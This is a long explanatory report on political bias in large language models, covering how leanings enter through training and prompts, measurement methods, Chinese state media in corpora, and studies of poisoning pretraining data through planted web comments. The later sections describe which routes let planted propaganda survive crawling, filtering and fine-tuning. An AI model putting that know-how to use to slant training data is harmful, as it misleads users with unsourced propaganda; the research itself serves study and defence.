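# Ideological manipulation of large language models: biased training data, malicious payloads and membership inference

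## How a language model comes to have a political leaning, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. A model's answers depend on the text it was trained on, the instructions it receives before a conversation, and any documents it retrieves while answering. Its developers do not write the answers in advance, but anyone who controls some of that text has some influence over what the model writes about taxes, immigration or a war.

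Researchers say a model has a political leaning when its answers to a stated set of questions systematically favour one political side. Ideological manipulation occurs when outsiders, insiders or governments deliberately change that leaning. In membership inference, someone with access to a finished model tries to judge from its behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Both depend on the traces that training text leaves in a model, which manipulators use to introduce a view and investigators use to find out what text the model was trained on and who wrote it.

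### Where a stance can enter

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer gathers an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web, and gradually adjusts the model until its predictions resemble what people wrote. If the collection holds far more praise of a policy than criticism, the model becomes more likely to produce praise, even though nobody tells it which side to take. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues in which models took on the slant of their pretraining text. Anyone whose web page ends up in the collection can influence this stage, as can a government that runs news sites, the suppliers who assemble text for sale or for free, and the developer, who decides what to throw out.

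Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset that shapes how the model answers. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. Data suppliers and annotators therefore influence the model, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights (the numbers that make it up) and trains a private copy. Much of the familiar leftward lean seems to arise during fine-tuning. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), Faulborn and colleagues found that models start near the centre after pretraining and move left with instruction tuning, and Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback shifts a model's opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income groups.

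The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the company running the chatbot, places before every conversation. It requires no training, and changes to it take effect at once. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes using the system prompt to steer Claude away from unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms. Anthropic found that this can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. According to a footnote, businesses that use Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, which can differ from the developer's.

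The last source of influence is the documents a model reads when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the chatbot searches the web or a database and answers using what it finds. A web author whose page appeared too late for pretraining can still influence the answer this way, since the page only has to appear in the search results.

### Manipulation, inheritance and open choice

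If a chatbot gives a slanted answer about immigration, an adversary may have caused it. One method is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the adversary wants. Another is inserting content into a system prompt or a retrieved page. Researchers call the planted content the payload. The slant may also be unintentional. Chen and colleagues point out that annotators who project their own views onto the answers they write could skew a model much as a malicious actor would, and their partisan fine-tuning experiments do not distinguish between the two causes.

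The developer may also have chosen the behaviour and said so. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude towards written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The technique resembles a manipulator's, since both attempt to shape a model's politics through training, but the cases differ in who did it, with what authority, and whether the public can find out.

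A model's answers do not show how it came to have a political leaning, so a test that places it left of centre is not evidence that anyone tampered with it. To establish tampering, an investigator needs the training data, the hidden instructions, or a copy of the model from before the change. Some cases are hard to classify even with that evidence. For example, a government may publish propaganda intended only for human readers, and a developer's crawler may collect it.

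### From questionnaires to paired requests

The oldest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Many studies take their questions from opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, used roughly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Other studies use the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. These questionnaires are attractive because researchers can compare a model's position with those of voters and politicians who answered the same questions.

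Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that political-orientation tests have their own calibration biases, and that forcing a model to pick from fixed options does not resemble ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes much the same criticism of the Political Compass.

So researchers increasingly collect open-ended answers and have people, or another model, grade them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer left, neutral or right, counted these as −1, 0 and +1, and averaged. The resulting ideological bias score comes down to a subtraction:

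S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

The score S is the share of a model's answers that lean right minus the share that lean left, so it runs from −1 (every answer leans left) to +1 (every answer leans right). If 60% of the answers lean left, 30% are neutral and 10% lean right, then S = 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.5. A model whose answers are half left-leaning and half neutral also scores −0.5, and a model that never takes a side scores zero, as does one that takes each side half the time. Because different mixes of answers can give the same score, the three shares are worth reporting alongside S.

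By this measure, the four models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, leaned left, most strongly on gender, race and the economy. The standard request limits what this result shows, because it told the model to align its answer with a specific leaning, whether left, right or neutral. The scores therefore partly reflect which side a model picks when told to state a position.

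OpenAI's own evaluation uses more ordinary questions, about 500 of them on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with more bias on charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones. It also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code, so the estimate doesn't show how often answers to political questions are biased.

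Another method is to send a model two matching requests, one from each side of a dispute, and compare how it handles them. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs in 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade whether both answers showed similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

### Covert political bias

Paired requests matter because some slant can't be seen in any single answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term covert political bias for cases where a model treats matching requests from opposite sides unevenly without openly taking a position. In their main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity when asked to criticise it. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to write what it called a blanket attack and offered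 narrower criticism, much of it directed at particular societies and movements.

Holding a stance is different from being biased. Phan and colleagues give the example of a person who hates cats but shows no bias against them in particular, because he dislikes all animals equally. Similarly, a model could state a left-wing view when asked for one and still write equally good speeches for either party. Another model could decline every invitation to take sides and score zero on S, yet hedge only right-wing arguments.

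One study measures two things across 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Sentiment Consistency measures whether rhetoric and framing are even across a pair, and Helpfulness Consistency measures how substantively the model engages with the requests. Both are needed because a model could do well on the first by filling every answer with so many caveats that it is useless, or on the second by arguing whatever the prompt invites, which makes each answer slanted. The frontier models in the study scored much higher on Helpfulness Consistency (64% to 88%) than on Sentiment Consistency (25% to 47%).

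Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's paired requests but 38% on their own Sentiment Consistency test. Anthropic's test mainly measures whether both sides get comparable help, while the Sentiment Consistency judge uses a list of 38 rhetorical techniques and lowers a pair's score when the framing differs. "Even-handed" in a headline can mean either. For every such test, someone must also first decide which topics are counterparts, which is itself a political judgement.

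### Whether models share their makers' politics

The best-known claim about where leanings come from is the title of an article by Buyl and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, "Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators". Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the team asked 19 models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe each of 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were on a five-point scale. Tags from a scheme for coding party manifestos linked the people to values such as human rights or market regulation.

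Western models wrote more favourably about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models favoured those associated with state stability and economic control, and were more critical of people whom China regards as dissidents. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini leaned progressive and xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, while Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small individually but could matter because so many people use these systems.

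Barmettler gave 66 models from five countries the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote and compared them with 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliamentary centre and, unlike in Buyl and colleagues' study, a developer's country did not predict a model's position. The two findings are probably compatible, because Chinese and American models are much less likely to differ on a Swiss minimum wage than in how they describe a Chinese dissident. Buyl and colleagues found a correlation between maker and output that is strongest where the makers' societies disagree, but the correlation does not show whether anyone intended the differences or at which stage of training they arose.

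### What the measurements depend on

The first difficulty is that a model's answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The closed models differed widely. On multiple-choice items, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, and the other two closed models in under 1%. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's politics. Preliminary results from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) show a similar effect outside the laboratory, where switching on ChatGPT's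 memory of past chats moved answers slightly towards the user's own party.

The language of the prompt also affects the leaning a model shows. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write texts for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral text fell between the two partisan ones. The prompting language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Yet 88% of all the variation was between differently worded prompts given to the same model in the same language and on the same topic. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that found nearly the opposite, with the choice of model explaining over 90% of the variance and phrasing under 2%. Much of this difference may arise because *Clash of Languages* varied the genre and angle of the text along with the phrasing.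 Rankings of models on a fixed questionnaire may well be stable, even though any single answer is a poor guide to a model's position.

Even a stable ranking of models may not hold for another kind of question. When Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referenda to leading models, the models agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, a kind of caution that a left–right scale does not measure.

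The graders have leanings as well. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that three judge models gave a plainly left-wing answer an average score of +50 and a plainly right-wing one −62. A deliberately balanced answer scored +15.5, on the left side of zero. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero under its own rubric. When three judges graded the same pairs for Amayuelas and colleagues, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge, although the judges agreed on which topics were worst.

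Anthropic reports that its model graders agreed with one another 92% to 94% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders. This is reassuring about consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. They don't share every mistake, however. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but never engaged with the request. Checks against human ratings are a better test, and the results are decent. In the open-weight sample that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had people rate, the human consensus fell on the same side as the judges' median in 80.5% of cases.

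The meanings of left and right also differ between countries. Chen and colleagues state that their categories are American, and the topic pairs of Phan and colleagues are American or Western too. One remedy is to compare models with local parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a comparison of some 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues with the positions of Sweden's parties. Most models were near the middle. Grok departed from the middle on migration, crime and gender, which Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, connected with Elon Musk's stated wishes for the model. If that is right, Grok's deviation results from a choice its developer made openly.

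The political centre in Sweden differs from the centre in the United States, and there is no obvious reason to call either one neutral. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", which assumes a neutral point to measure from. De Bie argues that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because every answer has to emphasise something. De Bie would prefer competition among openly different models to rules about balance. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and tests for even treatment instead. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before it makes recommendations.

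Manipulation is easier to measure than neutrality. A researcher with copies of the model from before and after an intervention can ask both the same questions, score the answers with the same grader, and subtract the earlier S from the later one. If a model goes from −0.5 to +0.3, it has moved 0.8 to the right, and people who disagree about where zero belongs can still agree on the size and direction of the change. The grader's own slant largely cancels out if it affects both sets of answers equally. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot seldom have the earlier copy, so they usually can't make this comparison.

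## Political content and state-controlled media in pretraining data

Even without an attack, a model can acquire a political leaning from the texts available for pretraining. Developers get much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that held more than 250 billion pages by February 2024. Its contents depend on who publishes, how often, and whether the pages are free to read. Paywalled newspapers contribute less text than government ministries that publish for free, and critics contribute none if censors delete their posts.

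Most developers keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to trace a model's answer to the text that influenced it. Researchers have therefore started with the few models whose training data is fully public.

### Left and right in open corpora

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, then the largest such model. They sampled about a million documents from four stages of training and had another language model label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

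| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining, broad web text | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Dolmino | Later pretraining, filtered for quality | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| SFT mix | Instruction tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| DPO mix | Training on preferred answers | 1.8% | 0.29% |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by nearly three to one in Dolma and by almost twelve to one in the instruction-tuning data. The remaining documents were labelled neutral, which covers both text without politics and political text with no evident side. The labels are imperfect, as the classifier scored 71% on human-annotated news articles, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

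Left- and right-leaning documents also came from different kinds of sources. The Guardian and HuffPost supplied much of the left-leaning text, while blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic were more prominent on the right. Among the 25 most common sources in Dolma, news outlets accounted for 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, the figures were 14% and 1%, and the other right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Selecting text for quality may therefore change the kinds of left- and right-leaning text a model is trained on, even if nobody intended the selection to be political.

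Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, among them migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For each issue they calculated the stance of the training data:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support stricter migration rules and 100 oppose them, the stance is (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5. Documents that take neither side are excluded, so an issue that rarely comes up counts as much as one that comes up constantly. The stances of the data and of the answers had an average correlation of 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. This is very high, but each correlation is based on only eight issues.

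The correlation was already 0.88 for the base model, which had only been pretrained, and reached 0.93 after training on preferred answers. Ceron and colleagues infer that the leaning forms in pretraining. Faulborn and colleagues found that models start near the centre and move left with instruction tuning, which seems to conflict with this inference. Both may be right, because the OLMo 2 base model mostly leaned the same way as the later versions but answered less consistently, and inconsistent answers average out towards the centre. The comparison cannot show whether instruction tuning strengthens an existing leaning or only makes the model express it more consistently.

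*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of eight models, none later than 2024, with both public opinion and training data. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. A survey had recorded what at least 1,500 Americans thought of each ruling. The researchers put the same questions to the models, collected documents about each case from five open corpora, and had Llama-3-70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. Two OLMo models, the only ones whose exact pretraining corpus was available, gave answers that correlated with that corpus at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the models showed no significant match with the public as a whole, or with Democrats or Republicans separately.

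One exception was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that did not match the corpora closest to its own training data, perhaps because it learned much from other languages. Another was Llama-3-70B, which matched Democratic respondents (0.48) about as well as it matched an open approximation of its training data (0.53). Most models, including GPT-4o, also matched several corpora that their developers may never have used, so a match is weak evidence that a model learned its views from a particular corpus. Large web corpora overlap and share a slant, which may be one reason models from different companies lean the same way.

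These comparisons are correlational. Showing that pretraining text causes a political leaning requires changing the text, training a model on it and checking whether the model's answers change.

### Chinese state media in a web corpus

*State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six linked studies, five of them about China. Some of the researchers had earlier identified Chinese newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government. The team combined about 530,000 of these with nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, and called the result state-coordinated media.

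The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. It counted a web page as a match if the page shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that people who compared such pairs generally suspected copying. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate.

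The matching documents were about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting it whole, which suggests that standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet. Excluding government domains would therefore remove only a small part of this material.

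CulturaX is open, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows exactly what their models trained on, so the second study used an indirect test, similar to formal membership tests but cruder. The researchers gave five commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models completed them almost word for word. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web text.

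Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. However, the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so guessing is a less likely explanation. The completion rates are good evidence that such wording was in the commercial models' training data, but they do not show how much there was, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise.

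### Changing the text and comparing the answers

The third study provides the causal evidence. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining separate copies of Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model with very little Chinese in its original training data. One copy was trained on scripted news. Another was trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length. A third was trained on Chinese web text with both kinds of article removed. Each copy then received the same instruction tuning in English.

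The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the original model, which had received the instruction tuning but none of the extra text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the copy's answer nearly 80% of the time.

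That percentage measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Some of the changes were plainly large. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 pages of web text both answered that it is. The copy trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted news denied that China is an autocracy, then described its system as a hybrid.

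All the Chinese text moved answers in the government's favour, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The most informative comparison is with unscripted news, which came from the same controlled press and covered similar subjects. Something about the scripted articles, perhaps their uniform phrasing, seems to make them especially effective.

The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers changed too, though less. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese, so later training can offset some of the effect of pretraining.

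The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in one respect. The copies were trained on the state articles at the very end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text best, whereas a commercial developer would mix such articles with the rest of the training data. The experiment shows that state-scripted news can make a model more favourable to a government, but how much of any commercial chatbot's stance comes from such news remains unknown.

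### The same question in Chinese and in English

If state media in the training data affect a commercial model, the effect should be greatest in the language of those media. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each answer into the other language so that the nine research assistants comparing the answers could not tell which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, although this average combines questions on which the answer to the Chinese prompt was clearly more favourable with others on which it was clearly less favourable.

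The result also held for other models when a language model judged the answers. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For each company, the larger model had the higher percentage. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, while questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

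The fifth study used questions from real people instead of ones written by the researchers. It took 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The commercial models were again more favourable in Chinese. Judging from the researchers' sample, only about 1.7% of Chinese-language WildChat conversations open with Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political conversations they examined were requests to produce new text, often for school essays or work, so a slant in the answers may reach people who never used the chatbot.

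These audits varied only the language of the question, so they show that language changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. This indirect influence is also weaker than the influence a government can exert over companies within its own borders. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese.

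### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study covers 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their dominant language. A country's own press is therefore more likely to have supplied much of what a model learned in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

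In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language. This is a correlation across countries. Establishing the cause would require training a commercial model on a version of the web that no government had influenced, which nobody can do.

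The audits behind these results are now fairly old and covered only models released in 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues ran the bilingual comparisons between November 2023 and September 2024 and the 37-country comparison in early 2025. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since described a rerun on current models in which the main findings held. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Every current model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models tended to be more favourable in Chinese than older ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same relationship between press freedom and answers for GPT-5.5.

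DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages, and its English answers included phrases familiar from Chinese state media. Newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases than older ones. Larger models memorise more of all their training text, so this increase does not necessarily mean that developers now collect more propaganda.

### Whether ordinary language differences explain the pattern

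People may write more kindly about their own country, in which case a model trained on Chinese text would favour China even without a Publicity Department. This probably explains part of the gap, since ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable in the pretraining experiment. But the state had influenced that text too, by deleting criticism and spreading phrases that people repeated, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate what Chinese speakers think from what they are free to publish.

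Comparing countries is more informative here, because if national pride were the whole explanation, Danish and Finnish answers should flatter Denmark and Finland, and on the whole they do not. Some of the pattern may instead come from the free countries, where competing news outlets often prefer critical stories. A model would then criticize a government more harshly in Danish because Danish journalists do. That would still be an effect of how a country's media work, but not of propaganda.

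Waight and colleagues also tested whether models write more positively about everything in certain languages, perhaps those in which they have seen little text. They asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. Press freedom generally did not predict these answers as it did answers about the speakers' own country, although answers in languages from less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China. The results also held with five other measures of media freedom, and when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. These checks make it unlikely that hostile English-language coverage alone produced the gap.

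Other explanations are harder to exclude. Press freedom correlates with wealth and democracy, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. A developer's later training may also work differently in different languages. A model may also use the language of a question to predict what the user wants to hear. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models adjusted their answers to a user's stated politics, and a question in Vietnamese might act as a similar signal. The results for freer countries count against a simple version of this idea, because questions in their citizens' languages did not produce comparably flattering answers.

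Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. They seem right that the influence exists, since state media text is in the corpora, training on it has the predicted effect, and commercial models show the predicted pattern. The size of the influence is much less certain, and the 80% from the Llama experiment is not an estimate of it.

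### When language and allegiance come apart

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, used the war in Ukraine to test a version of the assumption that a model sides with the country whose language it is using. They compared four open-weight models with a common base: Google's Gemma 3, the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa, the Russian-oriented Saiga, and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT developed for Ukraine. They asked each model in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed claims, including that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that the atrocities at Bucha did not happen.

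When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the composition of the training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than the community for which a model was built. One plausible reason for the Ukrainian-oriented model's result is that fine-tuning on Ukrainian text does little to improve a model's answers in Russian. The experiment covered only ten claims and one base model, so it cannot establish how common this pattern is, but it shows that a model's national label does not guarantee resistance to disinformation.

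This fits the Chinese results better than it first appears, because both depend on the text a model has seen in the language of the question. That text can vary widely within one language. Much Russian-language writing opposes the Kremlin, for example, and a model tuned on enough of it might well reject the official account of the war.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. An institution can have this influence without a hostile purpose. A smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that public health agencies influence models in the same way, and few people would object if a chatbot repeated the correct age for a measles vaccination.

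The loss of the source is more serious for political messages. Someone who reads a state newspaper can see who published it, and a search assistant can cite it by name, but a model that learned the same phrases in pretraining repeats them without a source. Waight and colleagues think that governments have so far influenced models this way mostly by accident, while trying to persuade human readers. Now that the effect is publicly known, governments and anyone else who can plant text on the web have a reason to publish text aimed at models.

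## Text planted on the web to reach pretraining data

A government that runs newspapers can get text into pretraining data without trying, as the scripted Chinese articles in CulturaX show. Someone without a newspaper has to add text to pages that other people own, such as a blog's comment section or a Wikipedia article, and then has no control over it. For the text to affect a chatbot, a crawler must save the page with the added text, the developer's filters must keep that page, the model must learn something from a few sentences among billions, and what it learns must survive the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot. Most studies have tested only one or two of these steps.

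Early work concentrated on Wikipedia, which developers use widely. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could change at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia text that reaches developers. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the first OLMo models, so Zhang and colleagues put the reachable share of that data at up to 0.27%. Wikipedia is a much smaller part of newer corpora. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, while 97% come from Common Crawl. Whether planted text can reach a modern corpus in large amounts therefore depends mostly on ordinary web pages.

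### From a comment section to a corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted under an article or blog post would reach a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They took pages that Common Crawl had already saved, replaced the comments with short test passages, and ran the altered pages through the public software that prepared Dolma 3. They did not post anything on live websites.

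Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Developers don't train on raw pages, so the next step was to extract the readable text with a program that discards menus and other page elements. The planted comment remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time.

The filters removed far more. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the remaining pages. A filter for English passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.055, so the whole chain is:

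0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

If someone commented on every page that has a comment section, about 13 in every 10,000 crawled pages would enter the corpus with a planted comment.

Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for the altered pages, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a comment below the article has very little effect on the score. This may also be why repeatedly rewriting the comments to get them past the filters did not significantly improve their survival. The language filter discarded well over half of the pages that reached it, many of which a developer building a multilingual model would keep.

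Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is rough because the estimate for comments is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the planted pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. It assumes outsiders can post on every page with comments, but in a larger count by the same team, only about 23% of such pages let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate to roughly 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, which a simulation on saved pages can't measure, and the crawler would have to visit the page after the comment appeared. For this pipeline, 0.13% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Commercial developers use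 their own crawlers and filters, so their rates could be higher or lower.

Advertisements, another possible route, failed at the crawling step. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without asking each owner, but a page normally loads its advertisements by running a script in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves the page before any script runs. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found that 92.9% were empty and none held a text advertisement.

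Using a crawler that runs the scripts hardly changes the result. On 10,000 pages loaded this way, about three quarters of the slots displayed the advertisement in a separate embedded frame, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for other reasons, but this also keeps them out of training data.

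Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, including opinions, so rewriting is a much better defence against gibberish and trigger phrases than against propaganda, which consists of ordinary sentences.

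### What remains after fine-tuning

Planted text helps a propagandist only if the model learns from it. To test this, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing small amounts of text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They gave each model new questions about the two companies and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. Before fine-tuning, models trained without planted text favoured that company 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate when it made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training text.

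| Model size (parameters) | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher dose, base models of every size ended pretraining with an about equally strong preference. At the lower dose, the larger models' preferences shifted much more than those of the smaller ones, which suggests that larger models learn more from rare text.

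Fine-tuning on clean conversations reversed this advantage. At the 0.1% dose, it left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. The remaining effect in the larger models may be partly noise, because each pair had only 20 test questions. Passages without speaker labels, which look more like ordinary web text, shifted the base models about as much as labeled ones but had no measurable effect on the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model.

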